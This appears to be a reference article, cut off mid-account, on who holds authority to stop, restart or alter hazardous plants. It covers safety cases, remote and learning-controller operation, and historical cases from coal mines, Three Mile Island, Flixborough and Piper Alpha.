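# Who may stop the plant: local safety authority, safety cases and off-site AI control in refineries, power stations, waterworks and mines

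## What safety authority and a safety case are

Refineries, chemical works, power stations, waterworks and mines can injure or kill people on and off site when control of the process fails. Safety law addresses this danger partly through local safety authority, which is the power of named people at or responsible for a site to stop, restart or restrict operations on safety grounds. It also relies on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. Many hazardous plants are not allowed to run without one. The duty holder, the company or person legally answerable for the site's safety, must produce it.

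Both arrangements developed when the people in control worked close to the plant. Some companies now use a remote operating centre, an off-site facility that monitors the plant, advises its staff or operates its equipment. Some have also begun to use learning controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from rules that engineers wrote. The effect of either change on safety authority is hard to judge without first seeing how an ordinary plant handles an ordinary failure.

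### A distillation column loses its cooling water

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. Reboilers add heat at the bottom and a condenser removes heat at the top. *Instrumented Protective Systems for Distillation Operations* (2010) explains that the column holds so much energy that a failure in heating or cooling can raise the pressure to a dangerous level. For example, if the condenser loses its cooling water, vapour keeps rising but no longer condenses.

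In *Assessment of Operators' Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns*, Mukharror, Harun and colleagues (2021) simulated that failure for two real columns in a Malaysian refinery complex. One of them, C-1, handles light gases, mainly ethane, propane and propylene, at up to 18.3 bar above atmospheric pressure. Steam heats one of its three reboilers, and hot streams from another part of the refinery heat the other two.

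The basic process control system responds first. This is the ordinary system that keeps temperature, pressure, level and flow at their set values, and it acts all day without anyone's approval. As the column warms, the temperature controller turns the steam down. A valve opens to send gas to the flare, where it burns, but the pressure still climbs.

Just under seven minutes in, the pressure reaches 20.5 bar. An alarm sounds in the control room and an automatic trip shuts off the steam. A trip like this is the typical job of a safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system that brings the plant to a safe state when the process passes a limit. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls for protection that is sufficiently independent of the ordinary controls and treats a failure of those controls as one way an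 accident can begin.

The trip on C-1 cuts off only the steam. The other two reboilers keep heating the column, and the relief valves open just under nine minutes after the cooling fails. That leaves the board operator, who works at the control-room screens, about two minutes to press a switch that isolates the column. Mukharror and colleagues concluded that staff out on the plant have no time to isolate it by hand, and the refinery changed its procedure to require the operator to press the switch within two minutes of the alarm. On the second column the operator has one minute. Both limits are tight compared with the ten minutes that EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems cited in the paper, treats as very likely to be acceptable.

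The board operator reports to a shift supervisor, who runs the crew and answers to the site's managers. But with only two minutes to act, the relief valves may well open before the operator can find the supervisor and ask. In practice, the power to stop C-1 therefore belongs to whoever is allowed to press the switch without asking. Someone with that power may still fail to use it. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, on an accident in Wales in July 1994, lists among the failings an excess of alarms and attempts to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down.

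At 21.3 bar all five relief valves open. A relief valve is a mechanical device that pressure forces open, so it needs no screen, signal or person. The pressure drops and the valves close. But feed and heat are still arriving, so the pressure rises again and the cycle repeats. The valves protect the column from bursting, but they don't remove the cause of the rising pressure.

### Five powers

Most of that episode concerns stopping, but control over a plant's safety involves much more. The checklist below, which is this reference's own, divides safety authority into five powers. No statute sets them out in this form, though each has some basis in law or official guidance.

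1. To stop. This power comes in grades. SB 966, a bill in the California Legislature, would let any employee, contractors' staff included, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. The same employee could recommend a shutdown. The authority to carry it out, in whole or in part, would lie with the qualified operator in charge of the unit.

2. To restart. Once the trip has cut C-1's steam, somebody has to decide that the steam may come back. HSE's guidance is that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification. The US rule on highly hazardous chemicals, which DOE (2004), the US Department of Energy, reprints in a handbook, makes employers assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators. For starting up again it asks for written steps, without the same assignment.

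3. To bypass a protection. Technicians who test C-1's pressure sensor may need to disable the trip for a while, or the test will shut off the steam. Until they restore it the column has one safeguard fewer, and it will look perfectly normal. HSE expects written procedures on who authorises an override, how staff record and review it, and what has to happen before the protection comes back into service.

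4. To change operating limits. Somebody chose 18.3, 20.5 and 21.3 bar. If an engineer raised the alarm and trip setting by half a bar, the board operator would probably lose more than half of the two minutes, going by the rate at which the pressure climbs in the simulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1910.119*, the same US rule, obliges employers to document safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure and flow.

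5. To authorise work on the plant. This covers maintenance and repair, where people put their hands, tools and sometimes their whole bodies inside equipment that normally holds something dangerous.

One person need not hold all five. A board operator may be free to shut C-1 down but have no say over the trip setting.

The permit-to-work is industry's standard instrument for the fifth power. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* describes it as a formal system for stating exactly what work people will do and when, and which parts of the plant are safe. It suits jobs such as welding, entering a vessel, or cutting into pipework that carries hazardous substances. Suppose a welder has to repair a pipe beside C-1's condenser. Operators isolate and drain the pipe. A responsible person assesses the job and checks safety at each stage, and the welder signs the permit to show they understand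 the risks and precautions. If the repair outlasts the shift, the crew leaves the work in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next shift.

When the work ends, the maintenance crew formally hands the equipment back to operations. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* also tells assessors to check that the person operating the plant knows what maintenance is under way and how long it will probably take. This is easy when the operator and the welder share a site, but an operator two hundred kilometres away, or a piece of software, needs another way to learn that the pipe is open. Otherwise, one routine valve movement could fill it with propane. HSE also says that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe.

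### Claim, argument and evidence

The five powers determine who may act, while a safety case sets out the reasons to believe the plant is safe enough to run.

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, wrote that a safety case should make a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is "acceptably safe" within a stated context. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still opens with nearly the same words. Kelly wrote "acceptably" because nobody can reach absolute safety, and "context" because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous in the wrong use. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in *Safety Case*, also ties the case to one application in one operating environment. A case for column C-1 in Malaysia would therefore not transfer to an identical column somewhere else with a different crew.

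Inside a safety case the parts have names. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, which sets out a notation widely known by its initials, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. The argument is the reasoning that links a claim to whatever supports it. Evidence is the test result, calculation or record at the bottom. Here is a small case for C-1, which borrows the refinery's figures but is otherwise invented:

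- Claim: if C-1 loses its cooling water while running at up to 18.3 bar, the pressure will not burst the column.
- Argument: two safeguards stand in the way, and either one would be enough alone.
  - Sub-claim A: the five relief valves can release vapour as fast as the reboilers produce it.
    - Evidence: the relief-load calculations, the simulation of the cooling failure, and test certificates for the valves.
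  - Sub-claim B: the board operator will isolate the column within two minutes of the alarm.
    - Evidence: the operating procedure, training records, and timed drills in the control room.

Writing the case out this way makes it easier to attack. Sub-claim A looks strong, since Mukharror and colleagues found the valves large enough for the worst case. However, they assumed that the force of the valves opening and closing would damage nothing, and an honest case would have to state that assumption. Sub-claim B is weaker. A simulation of the column shows how long operators have to respond but not how long they take, which is why the list includes timed drills. The refinery does not count the alarm as an independent protection layer, meaning a safeguard that works regardless of the initiating fault or the failure of any other safeguard. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the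 correct action one time in ten. The claim that "either one would be enough alone" is therefore too strong, and the case depends mostly on the valves.

A compliance checklist would have missed this. Someone could truthfully tick the boxes for relief valves, a high-pressure alarm and a written procedure for the alarm without checking whether two minutes is long enough.

Kelly describes the older, prescriptive approach as one in which operators claim safety by satisfying the regulator's requirements, whereas a safety case requires them to make the argument themselves. *The safety case in context* (2022), from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, makes the same distinction. The law sets the goal that risks be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the operator works out how to meet it and justifies the choice. The distinction is not as sharp as this suggests. NOPSEMA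 adds that good industry practice weighs heavily in what counts as practicable, and Kelly regards a prescriptive rule as a safety argument that somebody else has already made. Kelly also concluded that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case, after reviewing some that contained hundreds of pages of analysis and almost no explanation of what the analysis was meant to prove.

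*Safety cases*, which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, says the duty holder remains responsible for the argument even where a named individual inside the organisation acts as the case's "owner". It says the people who use the case should help prepare it, so that it reflects how the plant really runs. It also contains new, high-level guidance on artificial intelligence. A safety case should be open about where and how its makers used AI, for instance in drafting text or in safety analysis. That advice concerns the use of AI to prepare the case, which is a separate and easier problem than the use of AI to control the plant.

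Offshore operators in Australia must also work in accordance with the safety case that NOPSEMA accepted. When the Australian Government (2024) remade the regulations, it required operators to revise a case if any control measure that the case identifies as critical to safety is lost or removed. If C-1 stood on an Australian platform and its case named the board operator's response as critical, removing that person would require a revision of the case.

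### Autonomy and distance

Discussions of automated plants often confuse how autonomous a system is with how far the controller, or the person supervising it, is from the plant. Autonomous control means that a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Autonomy and distance can vary independently, which gives four combinations. The waterworks and the power station in this table are invented examples.

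| | Control on the site | Control from off the site |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each action | A board operator isolates C-1 from the refinery's control room | An operator at a remote operating centre starts and stops the pumps of an unstaffed waterworks |
| The system acts without approval of each action | The trip cuts off C-1's steam at 20.5 bar | A learning controller on a supplier's computers in another city sends new set points to a power station's boiler every minute |

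C-1's trip is in the table as an example of how machines on process plants have long acted without permission. Nobody finds the trip alarming, because it does one thing at one pressure and an engineer chose both. A learning controller may choose among many actions, using a rule that no engineer wrote. HSE's *Control systems* says that use of a learning system for direct process control "should be considered novel" and needs an adequate assessment of the risks. The guidance is undated and relies on publications from the 1980s and 1990s, so it doesn't show how common such systems are today.

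"Remote" can refer to a plant's distance from its staff or from its controller. The Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1910.119* (2009) defines a "normally unoccupied remote facility" as one that employees visit only periodically, with nobody permanently stationed there. Such a facility could still be controlled on site, by a simple box on the wall.

HSE describes three types of remote access for engineers diagnosing faults. Passive access allows only monitoring, active access allows someone to operate the plant, and interactive access allows changes to the software. Interactive access could be the most far-reaching of the three on the checklist of five powers, because a supplier who can alter software from another country may be able to change an operating limit or disable a protection, even without the right to stop the plant.

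Remote links and autonomy also go wrong in different ways. HSE's concerns about remote links are mostly about malfunction and interference, such as an unexpected operation, an unauthorised change to a safety function, or a fault that lets the remote user do more than the agreed mode allows. But in a talk that Hazards Forum's *AI workshop* summarises, Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at the technology company Thales, pointed out that an autonomous system can create a hazard while performing exactly as intended, in a situation its designers had not foreseen. A safety case that deals thoroughly with the communications link may therefore do very little to address hazards from the controller at the other end.

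Participants at the same HSE-hosted workshop debated whether the duty holder for an AI system is its designer, builder or user, and who should put the safety case together. Those questions are fairly settled at C-1, where a human operator is a few steps from the switch, but much less so in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where control is both autonomous and off-site. Does such control change who holds safety authority, or only the tools that person uses?

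## The person in charge: mine managers, reactor operators and waterworks operators, 1872 to the 1980s

In the oldest form of local safety authority, the law puts a named and qualified person in charge of the site. Britain did this for coal mines in 1872. American rules for waterworks and nuclear reactors followed in the twentieth century, and they differ on how close to the plant that person has to be.

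### A certificated manager for every mine

Methane seeps out of coal and can explode if it meets a flame. Because gas and fire travel through the workings, one miner who opens a lamp in the wrong place can kill people half a mile away. He can't tell what the ventilation is doing elsewhere, so somebody has to be responsible for the air in the whole mine. In December 1866 explosions at the Oaks colliery in Yorkshire killed more than 350 people, including rescuers. In 1872 Parliament required mines to be under "the control and daily supervision of a manager" who held a certificate.

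Soon after mines were required to have managers, politicians disagreed about whether "daily supervision" allowed a manager to run a mine from elsewhere. In a parliamentary exchange recorded in Hansard in June 1879, the MP and former miner Thomas Burt objected that the government's instructions to inspectors let one manager take charge of several mines and stay away for indefinite periods. The Home Secretary, Assheton Cross, replied that arrangements could vary with the size of the mine, provided they secured "real effectual supervision" of its everyday working.

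Parliament changed the wording in the *Coal Mines Regulation Act 1887*, which the Irish Statute Book reprints. The manager was responsible for the "control, management, and direction" of the mine. Supervision had to be "personal" as well as daily, but a certificated under-manager could now provide it. A candidate for the manager's certificate needed five years' practical experience, an examination pass, and evidence of sobriety and good conduct. Contractors who dug the coal could not be managers, presumably because they had too much to gain from higher output. The Home Secretary could order a public inquiry into a manager, with power to cancel the certificate for incompetence or gross negligence. Mines with no more than 30 people underground were exempt unless an inspector decided otherwise.

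The Act's general rules, also in the Irish Statute Book, touch on all five powers. If the person in charge of the mine, or of any part of it, found it dangerous, every worker there had to leave. Normal work could not resume until a competent person had inspected the place, stated that it was not dangerous and signed a report in a book kept at the mine, so restarting took more paperwork than stopping. Nobody could disable a safety valve or a signal "without proper authority". In places with gas or dry dust, using explosives required a competent person appointed for the job, who had to examine the area within twenty yards before firing. Parliament set many of the limits itself. The manager could tighten at least one of them but not loosen it, by ordering roof props to stand closer together than the statutory maximum of six feet. All these rules applied "so far as is reasonably practicable",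 a phrase that survives in ALARP.

Miners got a much weaker power, which did not let them stop the work. They could appoint two of their own to inspect the whole mine once a month, at their own cost, and the manager had to send the government inspector a copy of any report of danger.

The *Mines and Quarries Act 1954* kept daily personal supervision and protected the manager against the owner. Under *Management and Control (Mines)*, the part of the Act on managers, a manager who thought an owner's instruction might endanger people could refuse to carry it out until a second person, also qualified to manage that mine, confirmed the instruction in writing. The protection did not apply to instructions from an owner who was an individual, but by then the owner was usually the state-run National Coal Board.

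Much of this has gone. *The Mines Regulations 2014* place the main duties on the mine operator, meaning the company or person in control of the mine, and make the manager subject to that operator's overall control. They define competence by training, experience and knowledge, and not by a state certificate. Presence has survived, and in a stricter form: a competent individual must be at the mine and in charge of it whenever people are working there. (Queensland's mining law still names a single post, the site senior executive.)

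Fixed gas limits have also replaced some of the old judgement about danger. In zones where an explosive atmosphere may form, work that could ignite gas must stop once the gas passes 25% of its lower explosive limit, the weakest mixture that will carry a flame. People must leave at 40% of that limit. For methane, these thresholds are roughly 1.25% and 2% of the air. No work may begin without a health and safety document showing that the risks have been assessed and that the measures against them are adequate, which is close to a safety case.

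### A licence for each reactor operator

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 extended the idea down the hierarchy to the people at the controls. Under Part 55 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls, or directs the people who do, needs a personal licence. NRC's *Conditions of licenses* limits each licence to a single facility and to the controls it specifies, and bars the holder from transferring it. Senior operators hold a higher grade of licence, which lets them direct others.

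A separate NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.54, also titled *Conditions of licenses*, applies to the company that runs the plant. In 2009 it required an operator at the controls at all times and a senior operator in the control room whenever the unit was running. Anyone adjusting other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needed the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. A senior operator had to be present for start-up and for recovery from an unplanned shutdown. Neither grade of operator sets the operating limits. These are in the technical specifications, which form part of the plant's licence, so a permanent change has to go through the NRC.

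The NRC interprets the requirement to be present in the control room literally. Its *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) records a supervisor who left the control room for about 40 seconds to watch a colleague carry out part of a test. At the Byron station in October 1993, staffing fell below the minimum for about 22 minutes while one of the two reactors was at full power.

Britain relies more on the company. It began licensing nuclear sites in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale, and it does not license operators individually. Condition 12 of the standard site licence conditions makes the company appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations that may affect safety, and the regulator, now ONR, can bar anyone it considers unfit. Condition 14 requires arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. Condition 23 requires a safety case for any operation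 that may affect safety, and the company must derive operating limits from it. Duly authorised persons therefore have real authority, but only within those limits. ONR can also require its consent before a reactor restarts after a periodic maintenance shutdown.

An American operator holds a qualification that the employer did not award and cannot transfer to someone else, which should make it easier to refuse the employer's instructions. The British arrangement's advantage is that it connects the person's powers to the reasons for believing the plant is safe. It is hard to say which matters more, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suggests that a government licence helps less than it appears to if nobody has thought through the kind of accident its holder faces.

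### The operator in responsible charge

Cities began to filter and chlorinate their water supplies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Waterworks then needed qualified operators, because a wrong dose could make thousands of people ill without anyone at the works noticing. New Jersey seems to have been the first state to make operators' licences compulsory, in 1918. Many other states started with voluntary certification and made it compulsory decades later.

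The state usually grades water treatment plants by size and complexity, and operators by examination and experience. The owner must then name an operator in responsible charge whose grade is high enough for the plant. That person makes the daily decisions that affect the quality or quantity of the water, such as how much chlorine to add or which well to use.

Congress did not ask for federal minimum standards until 1996. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines of 1999 call for a certified operator to be available on every shift, but an operator can count as available while away from the works if the staff can reach him or her in time to act. A small town's treatment plant may be unstaffed for most of the day, and its operator may look after several others.

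Shutting down is also a less obvious remedy at a waterworks than in a mine. If a waterworks shuts down for long, pressure drops in the mains, dirty groundwater can leak in through cracks, and fire hydrants may run dry. An operator who doubts that the water is safe may have to choose between supplying it with a warning to boil it and supplying none.

### Three Mile Island

Licensed staff were in charge of Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on the morning of 28 March 1979. Two operators were in the control room, their shift supervisor was in a glass-walled office behind them, and a shift foreman was elsewhere in the plant. The automatic emergency cooling started when it should have, but the operators then turned most of it off. The times below are counted from the first failure, just after 4 a.m.

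- **0 seconds.** Pumps that feed water to the steam generators stop. The generators carry heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water warms up and the pressure rises. A relief valve opens, as designed.
- **8 seconds.** The reactor shuts itself down. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of the earlier heat.
- **13 seconds.** The relief valve should close, but it sticks open. A light on the panel shows that the electric power that opened it has gone off, and the operators assume that the valve has shut.
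- **2 minutes.** Pressure falls sharply. Two high-pressure injection pumps start by themselves and push in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.
- **About 4½ minutes.** Edward Frederick, one of the operators, shuts down one pump and cuts the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
- **5½ minutes.** Water in the reactor starts turning to steam.
- **1 hour 14 minutes.** The main coolant pumps are shaking violently because they are pumping steam as well as water. The crew stops two of them, and the other two 27 minutes later.
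- **2 hours 22 minutes.** The operators close a backup valve and the leak finally stops. By now the top of the core is out of the water, and fuel is failing.
- **3 hours 20 minutes.** They turn the injection pumps back on, but for only 18 minutes.

Frederick acted as he did because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to control the pressure. His training had taught him never to let the tank fill completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control and the system may be damaged. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank, which made it look as if the system had too much water. It was actually losing coolant through the stuck valve above the tank. Falling pressure should have revealed the leak, and so should the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve. The pipe reached 285°F, and one procedure treated 200°F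 as a sign of an open valve, but the crew attributed the heat to the valve's earlier opening. More than a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes, and the other operator, Craig Faust, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

The crew also had a problem with the emergency pumps for the steam generators, which started on time but delivered no water for eight minutes because two valves were closed. Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier, but investigators could not establish why they were closed during the accident. Staff may never have reopened them, or someone may have closed them again by mistake, either from the control room or from controls elsewhere. A yellow maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights. The delay made little difference to the damage, but it distracted the crew when they had little attention to spare.

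The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. Training was "greatly deficient" for serious accidents, and operators could read the procedures as calling for the actions they took. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, had seen operators at another plant turn off emergency cooling in a similar way. Thirteen months before the accident, he urged his company to send out clear instructions, but it did not. Roger Mattson, an NRC director, told the commission about a mindset in which "the operator was a force for good". Regulators had studied breaks in huge pipes, where machines must respond at once, and had paid far less attention to small leaks, where people have time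 to intervene and make mistakes.

The accident is the strongest evidence in this period against trusting local authority simply because it is local. The licensed crew were in the room and could override the machine, but they still misunderstood the reactor's condition. The accident is poor evidence for removing the operators, though, because the relief valve and its misleading light were failures of equipment and design, and the commission complained that the industry had neglected the people who run plants, whom it called "an important safety system".

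Someone off the site may have helped get the backup valve closed. In a telephone conference at about 6 a.m., Leland Rogers of Babcock & Wilcox asked whether the valve was shut, and word soon came back that it was. Investigators could not establish whether his question prompted the closure, whether a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, or whether the crew had just run out of other ideas. In the first two accounts, the idea came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours dealing with the alarms.

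### Permission to break the rules

NRC responded partly by requiring more qualified people on each shift. In 1980 it told companies to keep a senior operator in the control room at all times except in cold shutdown. Sites therefore needed at least two senior operators, so that the shift supervisor could still walk around the plant. NRC's *Task I.A Operating Personnel* shows that when the commissioners approved a formal staffing rule in April 1983, they expected it mainly to codify existing requirements. Shifts also gained a technical advisor, an engineer who could interpret events but did not command the shift. NRC's *Issue 175* notes that the agency later encouraged companies to combine that post with a senior operator's, which gave one person both the engineering knowledge and the authority.

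The accident at Three Mile Island also exposed a problem with requiring operators to follow technical specifications even in an emergency. The crew needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that hold emergency water under nitrogen, to keep the nitrogen out of the core. The specifications prohibited this while the pressure was high, because nobody had foreseen the need. Chilk (1982) circulated the commissioners' proposed remedy in *Staff Requirements*, and it became final in April 1983 as paragraphs (x) and (y) of 10 CFR 50.54.

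In an emergency, paragraph (x) lets a company take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at a minimum, must approve the action beforehand. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had argued for requiring a senior operator because, as he understood it, ordinary operators were not trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications.

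NRC chose not to make companies get its agreement before departing from their licences. An internal review group had recommended that the most senior company and NRC staff available should both agree. The commissioners replied that this would amount to amending the licence without following the normal procedure. They said it would also shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator, perhaps to an NRC employee on the site who was not qualified to judge. Under the proposal, the company would telephone NRC, beforehand if there was time, and NRC would review the decision afterwards. NRC did not intend to punish a departure unless it was unreasonable in the circumstances.

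The rule would probably not have saved the core, since Frederick thought he was doing what his training required. It does show who NRC wanted to make the final decision when the written limits fail, although that authority is less tied to the control room than paragraph (y) suggests. The NRC staff notice *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the decision passes to more senior company personnel if they are available. They need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement, and the notice sets no condition on where they must be. The new US reactor rules of 2026, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, keep the emergency power but also let a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve its use.

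### The five powers compared

| | British coal mine, 1887 | US reactor, after 1983 | US waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Whoever is in charge of the mine or the affected part must withdraw the workers | Automatic systems or a licensed operator | The operator in responsible charge, though cutting off supply has its own dangers |
| Restart | After a competent person inspects and signs | With a senior operator present | The operator in responsible charge, sometimes with the state's approval |
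| Bypass a protection | Only with "proper authority" | Within the technical specifications, or outside them in an emergency with approval from a senior operator or a superior | Largely up to the owner |
| Change operating limits | Parliament, though the manager may tighten some | The company, with NRC's approval | State and federal regulators set standards, and the operator chooses doses within them |
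| Authorise work | An appointed competent person, for explosives | The operator at the controls must consent if the work could affect reactor power | Largely up to the owner |

None of these people holds all five powers. They have the most power to stop the plant and the least to change its limits, which legislators, regulators and companies mostly control. The damage at Three Mile Island came from the use of the power to bypass a safety system. Frederick could cut back the injection pumps without anyone's permission or a second person's confirmation, whereas the British mining law of 1954 required a second qualified manager to confirm the decision.

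The traditions also differ in how much remote control they allow. Moving a reactor's controls off site would have broken the 1983 staffing rule, which required licensed people in the control room. Britain's current mining rule requires someone in charge on site only while people are at work there, so it applies less often as machines replace them. A waterworks could often lose its last permanent member of staff without breaking any certification rule, as long as someone qualified was available by phone.

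## Flixborough, Piper Alpha and the rise of the safety case, 1974 to 1992

Detailed rules, such as the Victorian limit on the spacing of roof props, are easy to check, but they only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. By the 1970s British industry ran many processes that Parliament had never considered. Over the next two decades Britain shifted much of the work of identifying and assessing dangers to the companies, which had to work out what could go wrong on their own sites and, at the most dangerous ones, explain in writing why their precautions were sufficient.

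### From rules to goals

In 1970 the government asked Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to lead a review of workplace safety law. In 1972 his committee counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and argued that so much law encouraged people to see safety as the inspectors' job. Robens wanted the main responsibility to lie with those who create the risks and those who work with them.

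The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 followed. It requires every employer to ensure the safety of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and imposes a similar duty to protect the public. Lawyers call this goal-setting law, because it leaves the employer to choose the means. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so a sensible employer prepares its reasons in advance. Those reasons would make up most of a safety case, but the general duties did not require anyone to write the whole argument down.

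### Flixborough and Seveso

On 1 June 1974, while the bill was still in Parliament, an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. The works made an ingredient of nylon by blowing air through hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a highly flammable liquid, in a row of six reactors. In March staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue.

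The pipe had a bend and flexible bellows at each end, and it rested on scaffolding. The only drawing of it was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated how the pressure inside would twist it. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the court of inquiry found that nobody on the site had the mechanical engineering expertise to recognise the problem.

The pipe gave way two months later, on a Saturday afternoon. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, and 28 people died, 18 of them in the control room. Staff had authorised the work and restarted the plant without having to explain to anyone why the altered plant was safe. Companies now put such changes through a formal review, known as management of change. Designers also began to strengthen control rooms or move them further from the process, so protecting operators was an early reason for distancing them from the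 plant.

Two years later, an accident in northern Italy harmed people well beyond the plant's fence. On Saturday 10 July 1976, workers at a chemical plant near Seveso stopped a batch before it was finished and left for the weekend. The mixture kept heating itself, and hours later a safety disc burst and released a cloud containing dioxin, a very toxic by-product. The cloud killed nobody immediately, but it caused a disfiguring skin disease, mostly in children. The authorities, who had known little about what the plant could release, took about two weeks to start moving families out.

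The European Community's directive of 1982, soon known as the Seveso Directive, made companies tell the authorities about such hazards. Britain applied it through regulations of 1984, which introduced the safety report. Operators of the most hazardous onshore sites had to send HSE a report describing their dangerous substances, how a major accident could happen and the measures against it. Existing sites had until 1989 to comply. A site could run without HSE accepting its report, so this was still a weaker requirement than the one nuclear sites faced. Offshore operators did not have to write safety reports.

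### Two permits for one pump

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform run by Occidental Petroleum, stood in the North Sea about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Engineers designed it to produce oil and later added gas equipment beside the control room and below the living quarters. The walls between its modules could withstand fire for hours, but they were not rated for explosions (Sylvester-Evans, 1990, *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*).

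On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people: 165 of the 226 on board and two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which sat for 180 days. Most of the wreckage was on the seabed and the platform's senior managers were dead, so Cullen could identify only the most likely cause.

The Piper Alpha accident involved two pumps that pushed condensate, mainly liquid propane, into the oil export line. Pump B was running, and pump A, the spare, was out of service for maintenance. While it was down, a second crew removed its relief valve for testing and closed the open pipe with a metal plate. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018) explains that the valve's place was about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away, so its absence was easy to miss. The two jobs had separate permits, with no cross-reference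 between them.

The valve crew could not finish before the end of the shift. According to the *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's findings by the American chemical engineering body CCPS, the crew's supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how the job stood. The outgoing shift told the incoming one about the pump but not the valve, and neither log mentioned the valve. Suspended permits normally went to the safety office, where staff filed them by trade rather than location, so even an operator who checked there might not have connected the pump and valve jobs.

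At about 21.45 pump B stopped and would not restart. A production supervisor fetched the permit for pump A, and both the production and maintenance supervisors signed it off. As far as they knew, nobody had started work on the pump. The operators then apparently began to bring pump A back into service, and condensate escaped around the plate, which nobody had fully tightened or pressure-tested. Cullen concluded that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate may have fed the first explosion, at about 22.00.

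The men restarting the pump had the authority to do so, and they dealt with the permit they knew about, but they lacked a fact that another crew knew. A lock on the pump's isolation valves would have given them a second chance to discover it, but Piper did not use such locks. Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it or have enough training in it, and that nobody monitored it. A rigger had died on Piper in September 1987 in an accident that exposed the same weaknesses in permits and handovers, and Occidental had not corrected them.

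### Nobody orders the men out

The explosion wrecked the control room. Before escaping, the operator, Geoff Bollands, pressed the emergency stop, which shut off Piper's own wells. Local authority worked as intended, because Bollands saw the danger and stopped production without asking anyone.

Piper's fire pumps could have cooled the steelwork and the pipes, but they did not start. The crew had switched them to manual to protect divers, since an intake could drag in anyone swimming close to it. Divers were in the water so often that the pumps spent most of their time on manual. The practice was more cautious about divers than company policy required, and CCPS notes that an audit in 1983 had recommended ending it. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept everyone from reaching the pumps. Two men set out in breathing apparatus to try, and nobody saw them again. A bypass that began as a sensible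 precaution had become the normal state of the platform. (The pumps might not have saved it anyway. In tests that May, about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected module turned out to be blocked.)

Many of the crew gathered in the living quarters to wait for helicopters, as they had been trained to do. Thick smoke had covered the helideck within about a minute, and no helicopter could land. The offshore installation manager, who was in charge of the platform, never ordered the men to leave. At least 81 died in the quarters. The survivors reached the sea on their own initiative. Some climbed down knotted ropes and others jumped, a few of them from the helideck more than 50 metres up.

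Newswise's *Oil platform managers competence is key to containing damage during crises* summarises the inquiry's view that the manager was overwhelmed and lacked proper training for such an emergency. In his defence, he had lost the control room, the radio room and the public address system within minutes, and smoke had cut off the lifeboats. But many of his men were together in the galley, where he could have told them in person to get out any way they could. Hansard (1990) records the energy secretary, John Wakeham, telling MPs that such an instruction might have significantly reduced the deaths in the quarters.

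### Claymore and Tartan keep pumping

Piper was also a junction for other platforms. According to Sylvester-Evans, the three gas lines connecting it to its neighbours held about 2,000 tonnes of gas, and the line to the Flotta terminal in Orkney held about 70,000 tonnes of oil. Oil from two nearby platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, joined Piper's oil on the way to Flotta. The emergency valve on Piper's oil line apparently failed to close tightly, so while Claymore and Tartan kept pumping, some of the oil could run back to Piper, where it fed a burning pool beneath the gas lines. The gas line from Tartan burst at about 22.20, and the other two burst at about 22.50 and 23.20.

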